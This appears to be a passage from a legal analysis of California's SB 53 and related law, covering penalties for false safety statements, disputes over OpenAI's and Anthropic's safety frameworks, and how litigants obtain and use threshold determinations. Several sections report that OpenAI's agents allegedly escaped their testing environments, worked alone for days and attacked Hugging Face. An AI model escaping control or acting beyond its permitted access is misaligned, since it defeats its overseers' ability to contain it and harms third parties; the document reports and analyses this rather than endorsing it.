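The Act sets the maximum penalty "per violation" without saying how to count violations. The penalty applies to a developer that "makes a statement" contrary to the ban, which suggests one violation per statement, however many people read it. If M's company repeats its denial in a press release, the system card and a summary for the Office of Emergency Services, then on this reading it has made three false statements and faces up to $3 million. The company would argue that repeating the same false statement is one violation, with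 a maximum penalty of $1 million.

The state might add a fourth violation, because the Act also penalizes a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a transparency report with a false result is arguably not compliant. A sentence that is false about both the risk and the framework violates paragraphs (1)(A) and (1)(B), but it is a single statement, so it is more naturally counted as one violation.

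These sums are small for the companies concerned. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. That is about $1 million every 16 minutes. A company would have more to fear from the investigation, which could expose the file, and from a ruling that it had misled the public about a dangerous model.

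### Enforcement so far

As of December 2026, almost a year after SB 53 took effect, no action seeking a penalty under it is publicly known. In California's suit against OpenAI, where one might expect such a claim, the first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance statute but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 might still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

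The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the month before, did not mention SB 53 either. It named two recent chatbot laws the office was ready to enforce, one on companion chatbots for children and one on toys.

The complaint contains allegations of the kind SB 53 covers. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it.

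A claim under SB 53 on the same facts would face two difficulties. First, the assurances would have to concern catastrophic risk or OpenAI's framework. A model that escapes its testing environment is evading control, which is one of the three ways a catastrophic risk can arise under the Act. OpenAI could reply that the assurances were about ordinary security, since the attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state would answer that the Act covers statements about managing a risk, even if no catastrophe happened.

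The second difficulty is the exemption. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored the signs and went on describing its controls as sound, it did not speak in good faith. If it missed them, it may have been honest, and the outcome would depend on whether a reasonable company would have noticed them. The dates of the assurances would also matter, because a statement made before any signs appeared is much easier to excuse.

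The Attorney General may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law for a simpler reason. SB 53 gives him a claim for money, but he wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits, and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state ask for those orders. The International Business Times UK reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53 allows far more per violation, but the state may be able to count many more violations under the Unfair Competition Law.

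### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also lets the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements and missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. How violations are counted therefore matters more in New York, where a company that repeats a false sentence could face the higher maximum the second time. An online press release reaches readers in both states, so the same sentence could lead to a penalty in each.

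Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315, and a company should not assume that California's rules apply there. Before relying on honest mistake as a defense, the company needs to check whether Illinois allows that defense and who can sue.

The European Union's AI Act works differently. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, developers there make their disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California requires public reports. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model that, intentionally or negligently, gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (For other businesses that mislead authorities, the usual maximum is 1% or €7.5 million.)

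For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million, hundreds of times the California maximum for one violation. The rule also covers incomplete answers, so if the Commission asked M's company for all its evidence on M's cyber abilities and the company left out the early notes from the unfinished exercise, silence would no longer be the safest of the four choices. An honest mistake would be a defense only if the company had also been careful, which is close to California's test of reasonableness.

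### Statements to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must also be truthful with investors. Anthropic filed its registration statement (S-1) with the federal securities regulator in October 2026. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, including lawsuits over harm caused by the company's models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. By comparison, SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

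NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. Anthropic is thus telling investors that it may be wrong when it finds that a model has not crossed a danger threshold. Mint quotes a related warning that models could improve too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

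Under section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. They do not have to prove that the company knew about the error. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot. An honest, reasonable mistake about M that SB 53 excuses could therefore still cost the company money if it appeared in its S-1.

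Determinations are partly judgments, and courts are more lenient with judgments than with statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still mislead investors by leaving out facts about how it reached the opinion. "We believe that M does not reach Critical" would be protected if the company had done the testing that investors would expect to support such a belief, but misleading if it had skipped most of the tests in its own framework.

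Risk factors can mislead too, usually by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors proceed against Facebook over a warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data, because Facebook allegedly knew this had already happened. By the same reasoning, M's company could not safely tell investors that its models "may in future" give real help to attackers after its safety group had found that M already could. Anthropic did include past events, such as a September 2025 operation in which, it said, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a small number of cases.

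Once a company's shares are trading, investors can also sue over what it tells the public elsewhere, including in a system card. Unlike under section 11, they have to prove knowledge or recklessness. Pure silence usually isn't enough for a suit, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not a failure to speak. Much as under SB 53, it would probably be lawful to say nothing about M's unfinished exercise, but not to claim it was finished.

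A commentary on the site The State of AI argues that Anthropic had long risked little by talking about existential risk, and that such talk even helped its brand, but that a prospectus changes this because the company is liable for what it says there. The commentary is right that liability discourages understatement, since investors sue over dangers that a company left out. But they rarely sue over warnings about dangers that never materialized, so lawyers drafting an S-1 have good reason to add more warnings.

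Other plaintiffs read those warnings too. Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November 2026, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quoted the amendment that week in their suit against five developers. The passage they quoted warned that harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Anthropic can fairly answer that a risk factor describes what might go wrong, not what the company has found. A signed determination about a particular model is stronger evidence of what a company knew. But if M warns in its S-1 that attackers may misuse its models and calls the risk negligible in its system card, the hospital's lawyers will contrast the two statements.

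## Doing what the safety framework says after the determination

Even if M's company describes its finding accurately in every statement, it can still violate SB 53 by failing to do what it promised in its framework for a model at that level. The Act's penalty section, as Public.Law reproduces it, treats failure to comply with the framework as a separate violation with the same maximum penalty as a false statement.

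A company can break its own safety framework without its model causing any harm. Suppose the company promises in its framework to closely monitor any High model that large numbers of employees use. On Monday, 3,000 employees use M without that monitoring, and nobody has yet decided what level M has reached. On Tuesday, the safety group records that M is High. If the same employees use M on Wednesday, still without the monitoring, the company is breaking its framework, even though M has not changed.

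Monday may have been a violation too. OpenAI's promises, for instance, apply to models that "reach" a level, whether or not anyone has recorded that they did. But to penalize the company for Monday, the state would need its own evidence of what M could do, whereas for Wednesday it has the company's signed finding. A company can avoid this problem by stating in its framework what happens after the finding and before the safeguards are finished, for example that only the safety team may use the model.

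In the text on Counsel Stack, the good-faith exemption applies only to the subdivision on false statements, so it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own framework still commits a violation, though the penalty depends on severity and an honest mistake might reduce it. If the company also announces that it complied, the exemption can apply to that statement.

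### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The closest thing to a test of this duty came on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its main cyber tests. In one of them, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. It treated the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

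Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards against misalignment (a model acting contrary to instructions) that its framework requires at High. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said that the safeguards apply only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

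| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When misalignment safeguards apply | At High in cybersecurity, "for large-scale internal deployment" | When High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Role of long-range autonomy | Part of the description of the risk; its absence is also one way to meet the safeguard standard | A condition for needing the safeguards at all |
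| How to show that a model lacks it | Evaluations of long-range autonomy | Substitute tests, because OpenAI had no robust evaluation |
| Monitoring of internal use | Oversight that detects and prevents harm is one way to meet the standard | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI called inadequate for a safeguards report on internal use |

The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's text better. OpenAI listed the safeguards in one column of a table and the risks in another, and the words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risks column. An appendix then gives several ways to meet the misalignment standard, including showing that the model cannot act autonomously. If a lack of autonomy removed the requirement altogether, OpenAI would have had no reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. On this reading, the company has to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a report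 that its Safety Advisory Group reviews. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post by an outsider with no stake in the later dispute, reads the framework similarly. It lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of reaching High in cybersecurity without mentioning autonomy, but adds "probably".

OpenAI's reading is a plausible account of what the drafters wanted. The framework directs the company to identify how severe harm could come about in a particular deployment and then choose safeguards that address it. For internal use, OpenAI described the danger as a model escaping its controls and linked that danger to long-range autonomy. A safeguard against escape does little if the model cannot sustain an escape. OpenAI also called the entries in the column "guidelines". Another table supports both sides, because it lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible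 response to long-range autonomy but makes the report depend only on whether a model is High or Critical.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and its evidence was mixed. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported the conclusion. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security lab, gave it. But US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

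None of this proves that the model could have run a whole attack by itself. But OpenAI treated its doubt about the model's cyber ability as a reason to add safeguards, and did not add the safeguards in dispute in response to its doubt about the model's autonomy, which it admitted it could not measure well.

OpenAI could also have argued that the framework's requirements did not apply because it had only treated the model as High and never found it to be High. That argument would have been awkward, because OpenAI wrote in the system card that treating the launch as High meant "activating the associated safeguards".

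A representative of the California Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex has followed.

### Who should bear an ambiguity

SB 53 contains no rule for reading an unclear framework. In contract law, when other ways of interpreting a contract fail, California courts read an uncertain term against the party that caused the uncertainty. The case for doing the same here is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI wrote the framework without negotiating it with anyone. It could also have fixed the sentence at any time in the ten months before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was unclear, writing after he read the documents that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

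OpenAI can reply that a framework is not a contract and that courts hesitate to punish people who had no fair warning of what the law required. But the fair-warning principle usually protects people from unclear rules that somebody else wrote, so it helps a developer less when the developer wrote the rule. A stronger objection is that if every doubt counts against the developer, its lawyers will replace specific promises with phrases such as "appropriate safeguards", and the public will learn less from the framework.

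The sensible middle course is to read the framework as an informed outsider would have when the company acted, because SB 53 makes companies publish frameworks so that outsiders can check them. An honest misreading could lower the penalty without excusing the violation. Under that test, OpenAI would probably lose the argument over what its framework meant, but it would have a good case for a small penalty.

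OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, explained its intended meaning and promised to make it explicit in later versions. If this was only an explanation, the April 2025 text still applied, and a court would decide what it meant. If it was a change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days, by 7 March. A note deep in a safety report on one model is a poor substitute for a modified framework. A change made at launch also could not excuse any earlier large-scale internal use.

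The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. SB 53 makes it easy to clarify a rule, so a developer that finds an ambiguity gains little by waiting.

It is also uncertain whether the *Preparedness Framework* was the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February. OpenAI did not publish the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under the Act, until 28 May (OpenAI 2026). If it had designated a document other than the *Preparedness Framework* before then, the Midas Project's SB 53 claim would have to rest on that document's wording. This question has to be answered before the others, and a company can answer it by stating which document is its framework under the Act.

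### Ways out of a promise

A developer that does not want to carry out a promise in its framework can change it. SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material modification, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the Act does not forbid changes that weaken protection. The framework must still cover the subjects the Act lists, including thresholds, mitigations and risks from internal use.

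The simplest way to change the framework is to redefine the threshold. Suppose M's safety group records High on 1 March, and on 2 March the company redefines High so that M falls below it. The company has until 1 April to publish the new definition, so it could apply it for a month before outsiders knew. Its justification would have to be truthful, because it is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the company would risk a penalty if it cited new research when its real reason was M's release date. Developers do have good reasons to redefine thresholds, since they write many of them before anyone knows how to test for the ability. Timing matters most, because a change made before the test results arrive is much easier to defend.

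The company could instead keep the threshold and loosen the safeguards. OpenAI's framework already allows this if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is lowering them, and remain more protective than the other developer. A company that met these conditions would be complying with its framework while giving less protection than before.

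A developer can delay its determination without amending its framework, because SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework also does not limit how long the Safety Advisory Group may spend on further research. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, several specialists thought that the models involved had met the Critical definition, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. When Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked OpenAI whether they had, the company did not answer and instead promised a technical report after a review.

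A review is a legitimate reason to wait. The Critical definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder, who thought the models had met the definition, accepted that the phrase left room for dispute. The company's conduct in the meantime separates investigation from evasion. OpenAI committed itself in the *Preparedness Framework* to begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. A judge will probably see a request from M's group for six more weeks of testing as careful if the company restricts M during those weeks, and as a way to avoid the answer if the company sells M freely.

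Vague drafting can make these maneuvers unnecessary. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the framework requires and which it only allows, and its title states its conclusion. OpenAI's decision rules give that conclusion some support, because the chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept the remaining risk and decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The conclusion is too strong if it means that the framework contains no commitments, since OpenAI did write that High models "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment. But the chief executive's discretion would make a violation harder to prove.

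OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes fewer promises that a court could measure than its *Preparedness Framework* does. It describes tiers of capability but attaches no particular safeguard to any of them, and it commits the company to "appropriate" mitigations. A determination under this framework therefore triggers fewer specific duties.

After the July attack, the Midas Project's founder pointed out that models which had reportedly worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's February argument no longer explained any missing safeguards. By then, however, the *Frontier Governance Framework* was the legal document. The state would have to argue that OpenAI's mitigations were not appropriate, or rely on one of the framework's few concrete entries, under which the company runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default" (limited outside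 connections). OpenAI could answer that it did restrict connections and that the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about.

### Anthropic's rewrite

In a post before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would be its document under the Act and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It praised the law for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon safety commitments as models improved or competition grew.

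On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the Act took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

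Anthropic said that capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the old policy had mixed together. Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals on which it will grade itself.

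These reasons deserve some weight. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had just shown how much trouble an ambiguous promise can cause, and a pause by one company does less good if its rivals carry on. But a company can fix ambiguity by defining its thresholds better, without dropping its promise to pause. That promise was the one most likely to cost the company money if it determined that a model had crossed a threshold.

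SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the policy was voluntary. Even if the policy had been Anthropic's framework under the Act, the company could have made the same change by publishing it with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published the new version on the day it took effect. The Act would have prevented a secret change, which is what Anthropic had praised it for, but it lets a developer abandon a commitment openly.

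Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July, including the May version that reworded CB-2. To know what Anthropic had promised when it released a particular model, a regulator or plaintiff has to find the version in force that day and compare it with the Frontier Compliance Framework, the only one of the two enforceable under SB 53.

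## How opponents obtain the determination and put it before a court

Anyone can download a developer's framework and system cards, but the signed determination, the test data and the messages between the people who decided are in the company's own files. An opponent can use these files at trial only if the company kept them, the opponent has the power to demand them and can defeat any claim that they are secret, and a judge agrees to let the jury see them. Different rules govern each of these conditions, so a company may have to hand over a document that the judge then keeps from the jury.

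### Keeping the files

On 3 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to Altman, asking OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material. Some covered the attack, how OpenAI discovered it, and any internal review or public statement about it. Others were much broader, covering everything about the unreleased model involved and about any earlier unauthorized intrusion by an OpenAI model. The attorneys general also listed all "current or past" evaluations that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, the policies meant to keep evaluations safe, and any concerns, complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing.

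The attorneys general did not mention thresholds, but developers base cybersecurity determinations on hacking evaluations, so the request probably covers the scores and the reports that rely on them, including those for models not involved in the attack. The category for complaints would cover an objection from a member of the safety group.

The attorneys general added that failing to preserve this material could lead to "spoliation sanctions", penalties for destroying or losing evidence. American courts expect a company to keep relevant material once it has good reason to expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI's duty probably began in July, when it learned what its agents had done, rather than with the letter. After the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not expect a lawsuit.

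If a company loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling jurors to assume they were unfavorable or deciding the case against the company.

This distinction matters to AI developers, whose tests generate more data than they can easily store. The attorneys general quoted a report that OpenAI runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the output. A judge may forgive the loss of some raw logs, but the signed determination, its drafts and the messages between the people who made it take up almost no space, so losing them would look deliberate. Many workplace chat systems delete old messages automatically, and a company that expects a lawsuit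 has to turn that feature off.

Before a company expects a lawsuit, it can usually delete drafts and chats about the determination under an ordinary retention policy. SB 53's five-year retention rule does not prevent this, because it covers only the material that a developer redacts from documents it publishes under the Act.

SB 53 also creates new records. A large developer must give the employees who assess catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers and violations internally. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses (AGORA). If an engineer uses this channel to complain that M's determination is wrong, the complaint becomes a dated document that the company must share with its leaders. The developer also may not use a contract to stop these employees from taking such concerns to the state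 Attorney General, who may then know about M's determination before sending any demand for it.

### Demanding the files

The August letter was a request, but on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, which is legally enforceable. State attorneys general can generally issue investigative subpoenas before they sue anyone. A private plaintiff usually has to file a complaint first and, in federal court, may have to wait until the judge refuses to dismiss it.

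Federal courts allow discovery of material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. California's test is also generous. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), an employee who said she had lost a promotion because of her sex demanded every document relating to her employer's affirmative action plan since 1981. The California Court of Appeal allowed the request because it was reasonably likely to lead to usable evidence, even if the documents themselves were not usable.

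The hospital could request every document about M's cybersecurity tests in the same way. The company might persuade a judge to limit the request to one version of the model or to exclude the raw logs. But it would be very unlikely to keep out the signed determination, because that document is short and concerns the ability that the hospital says the criminal used.

### Lawyers' advice and lawyers' reports

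Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, but it does not protect the facts they discuss. Suppose a tester emails the company's lawyer: "M broke into the test network in four runs out of ten. Are we exposed?" The company can withhold the email, but the hospital can still ask the tester under oath how often M broke into the network, and she has to answer.

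Copying a lawyer on a determination does not make it privileged. In *Cloud*, the employer claimed the privilege for reviews of its hiring practices. The court rejected the claim because nothing suggested that the reviews were confidential messages to a lawyer, and federal officials could inspect them. A privilege claim for a threshold determination faces a similar problem, because the determination goes to the executives who decide whether to release the model and the company publishes a summary of it.

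The privilege matters more when lawyers soften the testers' wording, because the hospital may never see the emails about the change. The hospital may still obtain any earlier version that circulated among the testers for ordinary business reasons, and it can ask the testers what they had concluded. The privilege also does not cover advice a client seeks in order to commit fraud.

A company can lose the privilege by using the advice as a defense. If California sued M's company over a misleading statement, the company might answer that it acted in good faith because its lawyers had approved the text. A judge would then probably order it to produce what the lawyers wrote.

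Work-product protection separately covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. *In re Capital One* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, shows its limits. The bank Capital One had a standing contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate any break-in. After confirming a data breach in July 2019, the bank hired outside lawyers, who signed a new agreement with Mandiant for the same services under their direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first. The report later went to the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

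The court applied a two-part test. Litigation had to be a real likelihood when the document was written, and the document had to be one the company would not have created in essentially the same form without the prospect of litigation. Capital One passed the first part but failed the second, because it had already arranged to receive the same information for business reasons. The report's wide distribution was further evidence of a business purpose. The court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs the report under a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it.

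A threshold determination made before release has a weaker claim to work-product protection than Mandiant's report. No one has been harmed yet, so a lawsuit is usually only a possibility, and the developer's framework calls for the assessment whether or not anyone sues. Claiming protection could also backfire. If M's company argued that it wrote the determination in March because it expected litigation, the hospital would reply that the company's duty to preserve its files also began in March, and would ask what happened to the chat messages.

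The protection is more likely to apply after an accident. Also, not all courts follow the *Capital One* approach. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* points to courts that protect an investigation with several purposes if preparing for litigation was a key one. In a case over a breach at the credit bureau Experian, a California federal court protected a Mandiant report because Mandiant's earlier work for Experian was separate. Even in *Capital One*, the magistrate judge who first ordered production of the final report refused to order production of related materials, according to JD Supra's *Magistrate Judge Finds Data Breach Investigation Report Not Privileged*.

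Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on contract. The court answered that a company could use different firms, teams or instructions for its legal and business investigations. M's company could commission one investigation for its engineers, which it should expect to disclose, and another for its lawyers. It would be a serious mistake to run only the second and withhold the results from the engineers who have to fix M.

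### A privilege for honest self-criticism

Companies have asked courts for a privilege that would protect candid reviews of their own conduct, arguing that people will write less honestly if an opponent may later read what they wrote. A federal court first recognized such a privilege in 1970, for the minutes of hospital staff meetings on patient care.

In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the argument for keeping routine safety reviews secret. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck, and he blamed oil from a leaking mooring fitting. The company withheld most of the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and the jury found that it had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered the company to hand over the minutes and gave Dowling a new trial.

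The court doubted that companies would stop reviewing safety just because a plaintiff might obtain the results, since they also want to avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. Carmakers had kept testing their products after an internal cost memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. The court was also concerned that plaintiffs would lose internal reviews as evidence, because these can show whether a company knew about a hazard and how it responded. Without them, punitive damages would be nearly impossible to prove.

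*Dowling* left developers two possible arguments against disclosure. The court distinguished routine reviews from investigations after an accident, where it thought candor was easier to discourage. It also thought it might be unfair to make a company hand over damaging assessments that the government had required. Because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow a framework, M's company could argue that the government required its determination.

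That argument has two weaknesses even in federal court. The *Dowling* court said no document could qualify unless the company had expected to keep it confidential and had done so, but SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the assessment. Another federal appeals court had refused to apply the privilege when a government agency, rather than a private plaintiff, wanted the documents.

California's courts are stricter still. In *Cloud*, the Court of Appeal ordered the employer to produce the reviews even though federal law had required them, reasoning that California judges have no power to create privileges. Section 911 in the California Evidence Code's *General Provisions Relating To Privileges* (2007) allows people and companies to withhold documents only where a statute provides for it. The Legislature had protected certain reviews of doctors by other doctors, and the court took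 this as proof that the Legislature knew how to write such a rule when it wanted one. Legislatures have protected safety reports in some other industries, but SB 53 does not make a determination privileged.

Which of the two decisions applies depends on the claim as well as the court. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal court applies state privilege law to state-law claims. The hospital's negligence claim against M's company would therefore probably fall under *Cloud* even in a federal court in California. *Dowling* would apply to a federal claim there, such as an investor's suit for securities fraud.

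### Trade secrets and confidential reports

A determination may contain real secrets, such as how testers persuaded M to attack a network. California's trade-secret privilege is not absolute, according to *Cloud*, because a judge can order disclosure under a protective order. Such an order is often the best solution for M's file, because the hospital's lawyers and experts could read the working attack without exposing it to more criminals. The company could also ask the judge before trial to keep the dangerous details out of open court.

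SB 53 lets a developer redact a passage from the version it publishes, but the redaction gives it no right to withhold the passage in a lawsuit. The developer's public description of what it removed may even help the hospital's lawyers word their request.

The Act also exempts some documents from California's Public Records Act, which lets people request documents from government agencies. The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of assessments of internal use, and reports from employees who assess risk. A journalist therefore cannot use that law to get M's summary from the Office of Emergency Services. The hospital can still ask the company for the company's copy, because the exemption concerns what the state must release. The state can pass incident and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor and federal agencies after weighing the security risks.

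### Why hearsay rules rarely keep it out

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. But under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 801* (2010), a company's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. According to the official notes, the statement needs no guarantee of trustworthiness, and the rule covers internal records even if the company never meant to show them to outsiders.

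Lawyers call this an admission even when the company has not admitted anything. The evidence treatise chapter *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents* explains that the rule-makers replaced the word with "statements" in 2011 for that reason. The hospital could use a boast about M's excellent test scores as easily as an expression of embarrassment. A further amendment to Rule 801, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered to take effect on 1 December, covers witnesses' earlier statements and does not change the rule for parties.

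Federal and California courts treat employees' statements differently. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, another chapter of the treatise, gives the example of a company's truck driver who hits a car and says he should not have been drinking. Many older decisions would have excluded his remark in a suit against the company because nobody had authorized him to speak for it. The federal rule now admits an employee's statement if it concerns a matter within his job and he made it while he still worked for the company.

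California has kept more of the older approach. Section 1220 of its Evidence Code admits a party's own statement, much as the federal rule does. Section 1222 covers statements by people the party authorized to speak "for" it, and the notes to the federal rule suggest this may mean only statements to outsiders. A chief executive clearly qualifies, but a junior tester often does not. A determination the company adopted as its official finding should count as the company's own statement under both federal and California rules.

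The hospital can also avoid the problem by offering a message only to show that the company had been warned. The message is then not hearsay, because it doesn't matter whether the warning was accurate. That is enough to prove notice, but the hospital would need other evidence that M had the ability.

The rule for a party's own statements applies only when an opponent offers them, so M's company cannot use it to introduce its own system card as proof that M was safe. The company would have to call the people who did the testing or find another exception, such as the one for routine business records. But if the hospital reads out only a damaging sentence, the company can usually insist that the jury also hear the rest of the passage, such as the description of M's safeguards.

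### An admission that the company can still contest

A threshold determination is an evidentiary admission, so the company can explain or contradict it, and the jury decides whom to believe. The company's testers can tell the jury that they deliberately set a low threshold for High, that M had seen some of the test problems in training, or that a later study found less ability than the first one.

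A judicial admission, by contrast, binds the company for the rest of the case. The company makes one by conceding a fact in its formal court papers or in reply to a written request to admit it. The hospital's lawyers may ask the company to admit that M had reached High on the day of the attack. If the company had recorded a confirmed crossing, it could hardly deny the request, and the question would be settled. Hedged wording helps somewhat here, because a company that treated M as High only as a precaution could truthfully deny the request or explain what it did not know.

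### Unfair prejudice

A judge can still exclude a determination under federal Rule 403 or section 352 of the California Evidence Code if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it may lead jurors to decide the case out of fear or anger instead of on the facts, not just because it is damaging.

In the hospital's case, a judge would very likely admit a finding that M had reached High in cybersecurity. The judge would be less likely to admit a finding that M could help someone make a biological weapon, because it would have almost no bearing on the attack and might frighten the jury. Documents that cover several abilities are common, and a judge can order the parties to black out the irrelevant parts.

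A cybersecurity finding that quotes the framework's definition of severe harm is a harder case. The definition in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths, which has little to do with a hospital that lost its computers for several days. M's company could ask the judge to remove the definition and tell jurors that "High" is a technical label. The hospital would answer that jurors need to know what the label meant to understand how seriously the company took M. A judge might reasonably allow a short, neutral explanation.

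### Safeguards and findings after the attack

The hospital will also want to know what the company did after learning of the attack. If a company later takes measures that would have made the harm less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a court from admitting them as proof of negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make improvements. If M's company adds a filter the week after the attack, the hospital cannot present the filter as proof that M was unsafe without it.

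The notes to *Rule 407* still allow the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. If M's company claims that nobody could have built a better filter, the hospital can show that the company built one in a week. The company can avoid this by conceding that a better filter was feasible and arguing that it had no reason to think one was necessary.

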